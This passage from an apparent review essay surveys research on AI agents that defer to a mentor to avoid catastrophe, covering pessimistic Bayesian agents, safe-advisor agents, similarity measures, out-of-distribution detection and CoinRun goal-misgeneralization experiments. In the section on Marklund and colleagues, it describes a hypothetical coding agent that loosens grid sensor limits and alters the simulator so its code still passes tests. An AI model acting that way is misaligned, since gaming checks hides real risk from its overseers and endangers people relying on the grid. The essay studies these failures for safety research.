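Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the agent a list of world-models. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, so the agent never has to decide whether two states are alike. The list may be infinite, but it must include the true model. The agent starts with a positive probability for every model and updates them by Bayes' rule. It does the same for a list of policies that the mentor might follow. Unlike the agent in the Berkeley papers, it observes its rewards.

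At each step, the agent does the following.

1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a number β, which the designer chooses.
2. For every plan, it calculates the expected long-run reward in the worst of these models.
3. It selects the plan with the best worst case. The reward in that case is the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that policy would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor acts instead.

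In an invented example, a surgical robot finds the artery across its path and has three models. The last two columns give the expected long-run reward of two plans, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Probability | Usual cut | Cut beside the artery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artery makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cutting the artery kills the patient | 0.08 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Any cut in this anatomy kills the patient | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

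With β = 0.85, the robot keeps only the first model and prefers the usual cut. With β = 0.95, it keeps two models and prefers to cut beside the artery, which earns 0.8 in both. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three. Every plan then has a worst case of zero, so the surgeon takes over.

The robot may also ask for help when β is 0.95. If the sampled mentor policy would earn 0.9 in the sampled world, that is 0.1 more than the pessimistic value. With a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the robot then asks with 5% probability.

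### What pessimism guarantees about new events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result covers any event E that has never happened. If β is large enough, the agent probably won't be the first to cause E, so E will happen only if the mentor causes it first. The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The two worlds make the same predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can change the ratio of their probabilities. If β is large enough to keep the twin among the agent's models, any plan that starts by causing E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor.

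The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the twin. If w is 1 in 100,000, a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing, and limiting the failure probability to 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the designer can let the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world becomes more probable before the agent takes over. This helps only up to a point, because the twin's probability remains the same fraction of the true world's. If that fraction is 1 in 1,000, the agent still needs a β of about 0.99999 for the same 1% limit.

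An agent this cautious can still learn to do new things, because the mentor can set a precedent. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive amount. If the mentor causes E and the rewards continue, this refutes the twin, and the agent may then cause E itself. No value of β makes the guarantee cover every event, because some twins are always too improbable for the agent to keep. Among the events it covers, the guarantee blocks good ones as firmly as bad ones, since a cure that nobody has tried is as unprecedented as a fatal mistake.

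The twin must be on the agent's list of world-models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can compute within chosen limits on time and memory. The guarantee then covers only events that a program can recognise within related limits.

Another of Cohen and Hutter's results shows a limit of this protection. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. They prove that for any β, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half, so it does better than the mentor. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are not fair coin flips. E is certain to happen eventually, but if β is close to 1, the mentor, rather than the agent, probably makes the choice that triggers it. The guarantee therefore prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor would avoid it even in the situations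 that the agent creates.

The agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same point onwards, and the probability that the agent asks for help tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues class this guarantee with the results that measure an agent's performance only from the state it has reached, so any protection against entering Hell has to come from the guarantee about new events.

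The main drawback is computational. Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent can't be run unless the list of models is very simple, and they hope that practical approximations will keep its properties. They also don't prove how quickly the agent improves or stops asking. They know of no such result for agents in environments this general, except for limits on the error in predicting the observations and rewards an agent gets while following its own policy.

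### An advisor whose every action is safe

The same theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program can recognise such actions within the limits. Kosoy had already built an agent directly around this idea, using the advisor described earlier, who takes only safe actions and whose chance of taking the best one must exceed some number p in every state.

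The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the world responds to actions and what the advisor might do in every state. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. It draws a hypothesis according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action in the current state under *every* remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent acts; otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what it sees.

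As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, an action that passes this check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe. The check can work in a state where the agent has never seen the advisor act. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about its surgeon. Under the first, she sometimes ties off small vessels on ordinary patients, and she might cut beside an artery that lies in her way. Under the second, she does neither. If the robot sees her tie off a vessel on an ordinary patient, it can drop the second hypothesis. It may then cut beside the artery without asking, although nobody has shown it such anatomy.

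The agent can outperform the advisor because it learns from her only which actions are permissible, and chooses among them by reward. Suppose there are ten safe levers and only one gives a reward. An advisor who pulls levers at random earns 10% of the maximum and satisfies the assumptions for any p below 0.1. An agent that always delegates also earns 10%, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches 100%.

The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns something from each one. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so her action is evidence about which of them are wrong. With N hypotheses, the agent has at most ln N units of information to gain, and the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηp). However, the agent may drop the true hypothesis by mistake with probability at most η(N − 1). The table shows the trade-off for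 ten hypotheses and p = 0.1, ignoring the constant in the bound on delegations.

| Threshold η | Largest chance of dropping the truth | Bound on delegations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 2,300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09% | 230,000 |

Kosoy's bound on regret per step grows slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses on the list, and shrinks only with the fourth root of the run's effective length. With ten times as many hypotheses, the run therefore has to be at least a million times as long to give the same bound, if nothing else changes. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, and the designer has to set the agent's parameters for a given length of run.

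The condition on the advisor is also strict. Suppose a surgeon takes a fatal shortcut in one operation in ten thousand. An agent that regards everything she might do as safe could take the shortcut in every operation if it expects this to save time. An agent that copies what she usually does would not have this problem.

### A known form for the expert's behaviour

Knowledge of how an expert makes decisions can let an agent generalise even further from its data. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies an expert who controls a linear system, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action. At every step, the expert plans a fixed number of steps ahead to minimise a quadratic cost, then takes the first action of the plan. The learner knows the system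 and how many steps ahead the expert plans, but must infer the cost from the expert's actions.

Whatever the cost is, the expert's action in state s is Ms + b, where M and b are the same in every state. Suppose states and actions are single numbers, and the expert takes action −2 in state 10 and −5 in state 20. The only line through these points is −0.3s + 1, so the expert must take action −3.5 in state 15 and −299 in state 1,000.

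In higher dimensions, this line generalizes to the *affine hull* of the observed states. For two states it is the line through them, and for three states that are not on one line it is a plane. Jin and colleagues prove that any cost that reproduces the observed actions also predicts the expert's action exactly everywhere in the affine hull, however far from the observed states, so the learner doesn't have to find the true cost. If the states have n dimensions, n + 1 well-placed observations are enough to cover the entire space.

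Outside the hull, the error is at most a constant times the distance to the hull. This resembles local generalization, but it uses the distance to the hull instead of to the nearest demonstration, and it bounds the error in the action instead of the added risk. If the learner has observed the states (0, 0) and (1, 0), its prediction is exact in state (1000, 0), and its error in state (1000, 2) is at most twice the constant.

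This depends on the model being right. Suppose the expert's motor cannot push harder than −10. In state 1,000, the expert takes action −10, but the learner predicts −299. Both demonstrations fit the straight line perfectly, so the learner can't detect the error from them. An agent that relied on local generalization would have asked for help, because no demonstration was nearby.

Jin and colleagues show the effect of a wrong model in a simulation with two-dimensional states. The learner sees eight actions of an expert who plans ten steps ahead. It then predicts the first action in 1,000 new states for an expert with the same cost function who plans only four or two steps ahead. The table gives the mean errors.

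| Learner's method | Four steps ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the cost, knowing that the expert replans at every step | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Infers the cost, treating the eight actions as a single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Fits a linear rule to the actions and ignores the cost | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The wrong assumption about planning roughly doubles the error. Even the right one leaves some error, because the cost function has three unknown numbers and only two can be inferred from the expert's behaviour. Cost functions that predict the same actions when the expert plans ten steps ahead can therefore predict different actions when it plans four steps ahead. The exact result covers only an expert who keeps planning the same number of steps ahead.

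With exact data, the learner with the wrong assumption could not reproduce all eight demonstrations, which is at least a warning sign. When Jin and colleagues added 5% noise to the actions, it partly hid the mismatch, and the two cost-based methods performed about equally well at two steps. Jin and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and other kinds of cost to future work, so the theorem does not yet apply to tasks like surgery.

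### Groups of alike outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider transfer between outcomes instead of states. They ask how much information a designer must give a very capable agent to make it safe. The designer judges outcomes by a true reward function, but the agent maximises a substitute that it builds from the information the designer gives it.

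Their second theorem divides the outcomes into cells with known borders. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. An agent that learns the reward of one outcome therefore knows the reward of every outcome in that cell, however unfamiliar the others look, but learns nothing about the rewards of other cells. The mentors in the second impossibility theorem had a similar structure, with a separate coin toss for each section.

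The theorem also assumes that the rewards are independent of what the agent is able to bring about. It then states that a safe substitute must contain at least

(1/α) × D

bits of information about the true reward function. Here α describes the cell that is easiest to reach. It is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about an outcome in that cell. D measures how far the designer's safety threshold lies above the true reward that a capable agent would achieve with an objective chosen in complete ignorance of the designer's wishes. (Formally, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins, one with the threshold as its chance of heads, and the other with the mean of the ignorant agent's reward plus half its standard deviation.)

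The bound depends heavily on D. If the two chances are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With α equal to one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is often less than a photograph. The bound is impractically large only if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes an enormous amount of information.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this is the case for a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. Suppose the agent's objective rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid now risks a catastrophic blackout. The designer can forbid this trick after discovering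 it, but cannot list all the others in advance.

They estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is also unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would have to supply perhaps millions or billions of alternatives. They argue that grouping outcomes into cells would hardly shorten this list. Their argument uses a special case in which every policy leads to a single outcome with certainty and all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable. In that case, if one outcome is unattainable, so is its whole cell, and α is no larger for cells than for single outcomes.

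The large value of 1/α comes mostly from that special case. If each outcome were instead attainable independently with a probability of one in a million, and a cell contained a million outcomes, the probability that at least one is attainable would be 63%, and 1/α would fall from a million to 1.6. Real cells probably lie between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues concede that rewards are unlikely to follow such a pattern exactly, and present cells as an approximation to clusters of similar outcomes. A designer who forms cells this way still needs a measure of similarity.

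### Novelty or disagreement as the reason to ask

The assumptions lead to different behaviour when a state is unlike anything the agent has seen.

| Assumption | What the agent does in such a state |
|---|---|
| Local generalization | It asks the mentor |
| A prior that contains the true world | It acts if some plan goes well enough in all plausible models, and otherwise asks |
| An advisor whose every action is safe | It acts if all remaining hypotheses permit the action, and otherwise asks |
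| A known linear-quadratic form | It acts on its prediction, which is exact within the affine hull |
| Cells of outcomes | It relies on the reward of the cell if it knows it, and otherwise has nothing to go on |

An agent that uses local generalization treats novelty itself as a reason to ask the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's agent mostly ask because their hypotheses disagree, or because all the plausible plans might end badly. They can therefore act far from their data without asking about harmless novelties, such as a change in the colour of the surgical drapes, that would prompt a local-generalization agent to ask. But if all their hypotheses leave out the same danger, they have no reason to ask about it. An agent that uses a distance can detect that a state is unfamiliar even if nobody has a theory of what might go wrong there, provided the distance measures the relevant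 differences.

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference for practical reasons. It requires a list of possible worlds that contains the true one, and a feasible way to update on evidence. A finite list would meet both requirements, but they consider such a list unrealistic in many applications. Their agent works with infinitely many states and policies. They believe their algorithm was the first with a formal guarantee of avoiding catastrophe without Bayesian inference.

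The work on local generalization does not claim that the Bayesian approach is wrong, and its impossibility theorems do not rule that approach out. Its agent also needs a class of policies that includes the mentor's, just as a Bayesian agent needs a list of possible worlds that includes the true one. The requirement on policies is much weaker, because the agent only has to anticipate how the mentor might behave, and local generalization limits the harm when the agent predicts the mentor's action wrongly.

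## Where would the measure of similarity come from, and what if it is wrong?

An agent that relies on local generalization takes the action its learning rule proposes only if the mentor took the same action when queried in an earlier situation within a distance ε, the familiarity threshold, of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The distances come from an embedding, which represents each situation as a point in n-dimensional space. A surgical robot's cameras produce pixels, and distances between pixel images may have little to do with danger.

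### Why the embedding only has to exist

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues reply that it is enough for *some* embedding to satisfy local generalization, and that the agent doesn't need to know which one. The 2025 paper specifies that the agent does need a "nearest-neighbor distance oracle", which is any procedure that returns the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant query. Plaut and colleagues admit that building one is far from trivial, but they consider it easier than constructing a full embedding. That limited claim seems right, since a visitor can tell that she has never been in a street like this one without being able to draw a map of the city.

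The agent doesn't even need the exact distance, because it only compares it with ε. A detector that sorts states into familiar and unfamiliar would be enough, if it met two conditions. In every state it classes as familiar, the proposed action must be at most Lε less safe than the mentor's. It must also not class too many states as unfamiliar, or the agent would ask for help all the time. The proofs use nothing else about the distances.

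But the existence of a suitable embedding is a very weak condition. Suppose the mentor either operates or waits. Put every state in which the mentor waits at the point 0, and every state in which the mentor operates at 1. (Strictly, different states need different points, but a tiny separation is enough.) The mentor takes the same action in all states at the same point, so borrowing the action from one for another loses no payoff. States at different points are 1 apart, and payoffs never differ by more than 1. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 1, in one dimension, for every mentor and all payoffs.

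With ε = 0.5, an agent that had these distances would never copy a wrong action. But to compute them, it would have to know what the mentor does in every state, which would leave it nothing to learn. A perfect embedding always exists, so its existence doesn't make an agent safe. The guarantee holds for the distances the agent uses, and the agent needs some way to obtain them.

### What a better encoding of an X-ray contains

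In the X-ray example, if the risk jumps just above 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues want an encoding that keeps spots on either side of the jump far apart. One way is to add a second coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. Spots of 3 mm and 3.01 mm are then slightly more than 1 unit apart instead of 0.01.

This fixes the case of the doctor who orders a biopsy only above 3 mm, where no L worked before. The payoff's drop of 0.29 now occurs over a distance of more than 1, so L = 0.29 is enough. An agent that has only seen the doctor send people home will now ask about its first 3.01 mm spot.

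Whoever adds the coordinate has to know that something changes at 3 mm. They don't have to know which side is dangerous or which treatment is right, but this still takes medical knowledge, which the agent was supposed to get from the mentor. If the designer believes that the change comes at 4 mm, the agent will regard a 3.01 mm spot as familiar and send the patient home.

### Can a designer make the assumption true by spreading states apart?

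A designer who doesn't know where the risk jumps could place all states at least 1 apart, which makes local generalization trivially true with L = 1. But then, for any ε below 1, only states that have occurred before are familiar, so the agent has to ask the mentor in every new one.

The bound on queries reflects this. It contains a term proportional to

|A| × (D/ε)ⁿ,

where |A| is the number of actions and D is the diameter of the region that the agent visits. A million states spaced 1 apart on a line have a diameter of almost a million. Arranged as a cube with 100 states along each edge, they have a diameter of only 171, but 171³ is about 5 million. They can even all be exactly 1 apart, if the space has 999,999 dimensions, and then the exponent makes the term astronomically large. In each case, the bound permits a query in every state.

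Changing the unit of distance doesn't help either. For the cautious driver who brakes 100 metres before the cliff, L was 0.02 per metre, or 0.0002 per centimetre. A 100-metre road is 10,000 centimetres long, so L × D is 2 in both units. If the designer converts ε as well, Lε and D/ε stay the same, and so do both bounds.

L and D therefore matter mainly through their product, LD. To limit the harm of one wrong action to δ, the designer needs ε = δ/L, which makes the query term |A| × (LD/δ)ⁿ. The table gives (LD/δ)ⁿ for LD = 2 and δ = 0.0001.

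| Dimensions | (LD/δ)ⁿ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400 million |
| 3 | 8 trillion |

A claim that local generalization holds in some domain therefore says little until someone adds how large LD is and in how many dimensions.

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the length of the run, so the agent doesn't need to know L. But the designer's choice of unit then decides how cautious the agent is. For 100 million steps in one dimension, ε is 0.0001, so the agent trusts a demonstration from up to 0.1 mm away if the designer measures in metres, but only up to 0.001 mm away if the designer measures in centimetres. Using centimetres makes the agent's regret bound 100 times lower and its term for queries 100 times higher.

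The number of dimensions is the harder problem. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. With that many dimensions, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues would schedule queries at 99.9% of the steps in a run of 100 million. But their proof actually depends on how many states more than ε apart fit into the region the agent visits. If the images vary in only a few ways, that number can be far smaller than the pixel count suggests, and a version of the algorithm tuned to it would query the mentor less often. In practice, a designer would probably use a neural network to compress each image into a short list of features, but the network may discard the detail that makes a state dangerous.

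### A coin that the detectors missed

Plaut asks whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs already compute distances in a suitable space. Nobody has answered this in general, but he and several colleagues have tested such methods in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right. In the test version it can be anywhere, and the trained agent jumps over it and continues to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that coincided with the intended one in training but no longer does.

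Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help. The mentor was a second agent trained on the test version, and at each request its action replaced the first agent's for one step. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels. The researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking, since any method does better if it asks more often.

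Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action to decide when to ask for help, for instance asking whenever its most probable action had a probability below some threshold. All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin and mostly asked once it had reached the wall, when it had already made the mistake.

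Trinh and colleagues recorded the agent's uncertainty in training and chose thresholds at which it would have asked for help in, say, 20% of the steps there. In the test version, it then asked in very nearly 20% of the steps. It would have asked more often if the displaced coin had made it generally less certain, so the test game was about as familiar as the training game, judged by the agent's own confidence.

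The other two methods used Deep-SVDD, which is closer to what the theory means by a distance. It learns a representation in which the training observations fit into the smallest possible sphere, and it scores a new observation by its distance from the sphere's centre. One version used the screen image, and the other used the features inside the agent's network. Both did better than the five uncertainty methods, though the image version was only barely better.

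An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five uncertainty methods and did about as well as the Deep-SVDD methods. In its announcement of the paper, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024) said the answer to whether asking helps is "mostly yes", but with "substantial weaknesses" in the current methods.

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask, this time directly on the test version. This would be cheating in practice, but it gives a standard of comparison. Both systems did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. The table shows how often they asked.

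| What the system observes | Coin on screen | No coin on screen |
|---|---|---|
| The screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The system that worked from the image asked for help when the coin came into view, while the one that worked from the agent's features asked near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The agent could succeed in training by running to the right, so it did not need to track the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the features could represent the coin and the system could still rely on ledges if they were easier to use. A more direct test would be to try to predict the coin's position from the features.

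If they are right, this is the worst possible case for local generalization, because two scenes that differ only in where the coin is have the same features, so the distance between them is zero. The mentor acts differently in the two scenes, but local generalization allows no difference in payoff at a distance of zero, however large L is. Computing distances in those features more accurately would not help.

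### Why simple methods did best in the follow-up

Plaut reports that Czempin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but had the mentor play the rest of the level after the first request, which is closer to what one would want in a dangerous setting. They also changed the random baseline, which now decides at the start of each level, with a fixed probability, whether to hand over.

Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks for help when its most probable action has a probability below a threshold. In the other, called "Heuristic", it asks with a fixed probability at every step. Deep-SVDD did not beat the random baseline, and neither did an ensemble, which trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones these detectors were developed for.

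The two experiments are more consistent than they first appear, because the "Heuristic" of 2026 follows the same rule as the random baseline of 2024, which had also been hard to beat. The rule works because the agent is more likely to have asked for help the longer it spends in a level. If it asks with a probability of 1% per step, it has asked by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 500 in more than 99%. Help therefore goes mostly to levels that are taking too long, which tend to be those where the agent has missed the coin. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If touching the wall were fatal, the agent would die in many levels before it asked for help. He proposes changing the game to make the wall fatal.

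None of these experiments ran the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, and none of the detectors measured the distance to the nearest demonstration. Deep-SVDD measures the distance to a centre, so if all the training examples lie on a ring, a state in the middle gets the most familiar score possible, though no example is near it. The CoinRun results are therefore evidence about the available detectors and the features they use. They don't count against the theorem, because the experiments didn't meet its conditions.

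A broader comparison had similar results. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand over to an expert, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot manipulation. They trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed substantially worse than policies trained with access to the expert and the test tasks.

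They also addressed how to choose a threshold before the agent has met anything unfamiliar, a practical problem the theory leaves out. They train a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training tasks, have the real agent act as the expert, and pick the method and threshold that work best for this pair. To make the weak agent weak enough, they have to know roughly how badly the real agent will do on the new tasks. They call this a minimal assumption, but it is a lot to know about an agent that is about to meet anatomy nobody has described.

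### Which errors in distance are tolerable

Suppose a designer trains a network specifically to preserve distance. The bounds show how accurate it would have to be. If the true distance is never more than c times the computed one, a state that appears to be within ε of a demonstration is really within cε, and the bound on regret grows by a factor of c. The larger bound may be a problem in a run of a given length, but it still shrinks to zero as runs get longer. If the network exaggerates distances, the agent is no less safe, but it asks the mentor for help more often.

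An agent can therefore tolerate stretched distances, and compressed ones up to a fixed factor. It can't tolerate a network that merges states in which different actions are safe, because no c is then large enough. The network also has to preserve the right distances. One that preserved the differences between CoinRun's screen images would place a scene with a displaced coin very close to one without it, since the coin covers only a few pixels. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is why Deep-SVDD achieved so little with the raw images.

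### Unfamiliar inputs to language models

Many current agents are built on language models, for which the distance between two situations is even less obvious. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that many existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not carry over directly, because they assume a classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, while a language model generates text. It proposes a detector that uses the model's internal information about each token, or piece of text. This improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and translation. In a typical case, a model that summarises news receives a cooking recipe. A person would easily notice the difference, and nothing irreversible depends on detecting it.

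Another approach compares a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that specialises it for a task. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that takes the ratio between the probabilities that the two versions give to a text. Fine-tuning should raise the probability only of text similar to the text it used. The ratio measures familiarity with a whole body of text, but the theory requires a measure of closeness to a situation in which the mentor took the action that the agent now proposes.

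Several kinds of novelty can also occur together. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical question that combines an unfamiliar group of patients, a recent guideline and a new task format, and notes that methods designed for one kind of shift perform worse when shifts coincide. A true distance would help here because it combines the deviations. If the question deviates by 0.8ε in each of three independent directions, its total distance is about 1.4ε and the agent asks, whereas three separate detectors, each with a threshold of ε, would all class the question as familiar.

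When nobody can measure how far a new state is from familiar ones, the usual substitute is the agent's uncertainty. *When to ASK* (2026) describes agents that consult a language model when they are uncertain, reasoning that agents show high uncertainty in unfamiliar states. The CoinRun agent is a counterexample because it ran past the coin as confidently as usual.

Language models may be somewhat better at indicating when they themselves are likely to be wrong. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was badly calibrated, so answers given with 90% probability were not right 90% of the time. But answers with higher probabilities were more often correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. An agent can therefore use the probabilities to rank its answers and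 ask the mentor about those most likely to be wrong. However, a safety guarantee requires knowing how many errors remain above a given probability threshold, which the designer can't determine from the ranking alone.

Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), whose results Plaut also reports, did not use a detector. They told language-model agents in the prompt that they could quit a task, and in one version listed when they must, for example if they could not rule out negative consequences. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, the detailed instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. A language model did the scoring. The experiment had no comparison with a prompt that only urged caution, so the gain may not come from quitting as such. Still, this is a large gain for a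 few lines of text. The method relies on the model's general knowledge of what is risky and does not use a measure of distance.

### How much error the guarantee can absorb

The proofs of Plaut and colleagues require local generalization to hold exactly and the agent to compute distances perfectly. The steps of their proof also imply what happens when both are only approximately true, as described below, but this is not one of their results.

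Suppose that borrowing an action can cost an extra amount α at any distance, so that

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s'))| ≤ L‖s − s'‖ + α.

This slack arises easily. If payoffs are Lipschitz continuous and the mentor's action is up to η less safe than the best one, as in an earlier example, then α = η. A constant error e in the computed distances also creates slack, with α = Le.

One wrong action in a familiar state now costs at most Lε + α instead of Lε. If M is the expected number of steps at which the learning rule proposes a different action from the mentor's, the sum of the added risks is at most

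(Lε + α) × M.

For states that are single numbers, a policy class of VC dimension 1 and a run of 100 million steps, M is about 1,400. This is the figure of 100 from the earlier simplified calculation multiplied by about 14, the natural logarithm of the number of scheduled queries, still without the constant and the smoothness term. With L = 1 and α = 0, the bound is 0.14. With α = 0.001 it is 1.54, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Multiplying the chances of survival instead of adding the risks gives a slightly better result, at least a 21% chance of getting through the run if the mentor is perfectly safe, but that guarantee is still too low to be acceptable.

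Longer runs make this worse, because M grows with T and α does not shrink. The table shows the two parts of the bound for α = 0.001.

| Steps in the run | Mistakes, M | Lε × M | α × M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 330 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,400 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 21,000 | 0.02 | 21 | 21 |

Without slack, the guarantee improves steadily, but with it the sum never falls much below 0.6, however long the run is. A smaller ε doesn't help, since the slack is the same at every distance. The agent can reduce the number of mistakes only by asking more often. If it schedules a query at one step in ten instead of one in a hundred, M falls to about 160 in the run of 100 million steps, and the sum falls to 0.18.

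The example of the mentor with one hidden interval suggests that a cleverer algorithm could not avoid this. Suppose each wrong action has a probability α = 0.001 of being fatal, instead of being certainly fatal, which the relaxed assumption allows. In a run of 10¹² steps with a million queries, the agent probably never finds the interval and visits it about 1,000 times. Its chance of surviving is then about 37%. In still longer runs, that chance tends to zero as long as the agent asks only rarely, so the guarantee is lost in the long run for any fixed α, however small.

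Detector errors have much the same effect. Let β be the chance that the detector passes an unfamiliar state as familiar when the proposed action there is wrong. That action may be fatal, so these misses can add as much as β × M to the bound. With M = 1,400 mistakes, a detector that misses one such state in a thousand makes the guarantee useless. To keep this contribution below 1%, β must be below about 7 in a million.

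Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 420,000 tests without a single miss. Each of Trinh and colleagues' experiments used a thousand levels, and a thousand tests can't establish a rate below about 0.3%. The tests would also have to consist of states in which the agent would have acted wrongly, because a detector may detect almost every novelty and still miss the one kind that matters. In CoinRun, for example, the agent rarely asked about the coin.

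False alarms are much less serious. If the detector sends 1% of familiar states to the mentor, the agent is no less safe, but it asks about a million extra times in 100 million steps. Its query rate stays near 1% instead of falling to zero, so it doesn't become self-sufficient.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They compare requiring perfect distances to requiring a perfect detector of out-of-distribution states, which they call a major open problem. They suggest that future work use a more realistic model of detection or a "less strict version" of local generalization.

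Such a version could allow slack everywhere only if the slack shrank faster than M grows. Large but rare exceptions are more manageable. If copying can carry an extra 1% risk, but only at one mistake in a thousand, the exceptions add 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,400, or about 1.4%, to the risk of the whole run. A workable assumption could therefore allow local generalization to fail badly in some states, as long as the agent seldom makes mistakes in them. Smoothness helps because it limits how often the agent can visit a region that is improbable under the baseline distribution. But an adversary who chooses the states freely could send the agent to the exceptions at every step.

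## Is the assumption plausible in an open-ended environment?

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues require local generalization to hold for every pair of states, with the same L, for as long as the agent runs. Plaut considers assumptions of this kind reasonable in many contexts but probably not in all, and he says that finding out where they hold is an important topic for future work. An open-ended environment is the hardest case for them, because the agent keeps meeting situations that nobody anticipated.

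### Do people transfer knowledge in this way?

Both Berkeley papers defend the assumption by arguing that transfer between similar situations is fundamental to learning. They cite a 2019 education paper by Hajian and a 2023 psychology paper by Esser, Haider and colleagues, *Action–effect knowledge transfers to similar effect stimuli*. The psychology study trained people to press one of four keys, each of which was always followed by a particular picture, such as a banana for the leftmost key. In the test, a picture appeared first, and people then had to press a key as fast as they could.

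Esser and colleagues analysed data from 24 people in their first experiment. After seeing the banana, they were about 23 milliseconds faster when they had to press its key than when they had to press another. After seeing a pineapple, which had never appeared in training, they were still about 10 milliseconds faster at the banana's key. After seeing a picture of a body part, which key they had to press made no difference to their speed.

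This is transfer between similar *results* of an action, the banana and the pineapple, but local generalization needs transfer between similar situations in which someone has to act. Nothing in the experiment was dangerous, so it can't show how much risk a person takes by relying on similarity. Esser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and allow for other explanations.

The result may not even be reliable. Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*. The first two prevented people from learning which picture follows which signal on the screen, and neither the practised pictures nor similar ones had a detectable effect. In the third, a close copy of the original, people learned the practised pictures but again did not transfer this learning to similar ones.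 Ahrens and colleagues describe the wider evidence for such transfer as mixed at best.

They accept that people transfer knowledge in daily life, and give the example of someone who can work the coffee machine in a new office because she has one at home. But everyday success supports only the claim that transfer often works. The local generalization assumption also requires that the harm be limited when transfer fails. If the button on the office machine released scalding steam, the assumption would hold only if the agent's representation placed that machine far from the one at home, however alike they look.

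### Why careful mentors help

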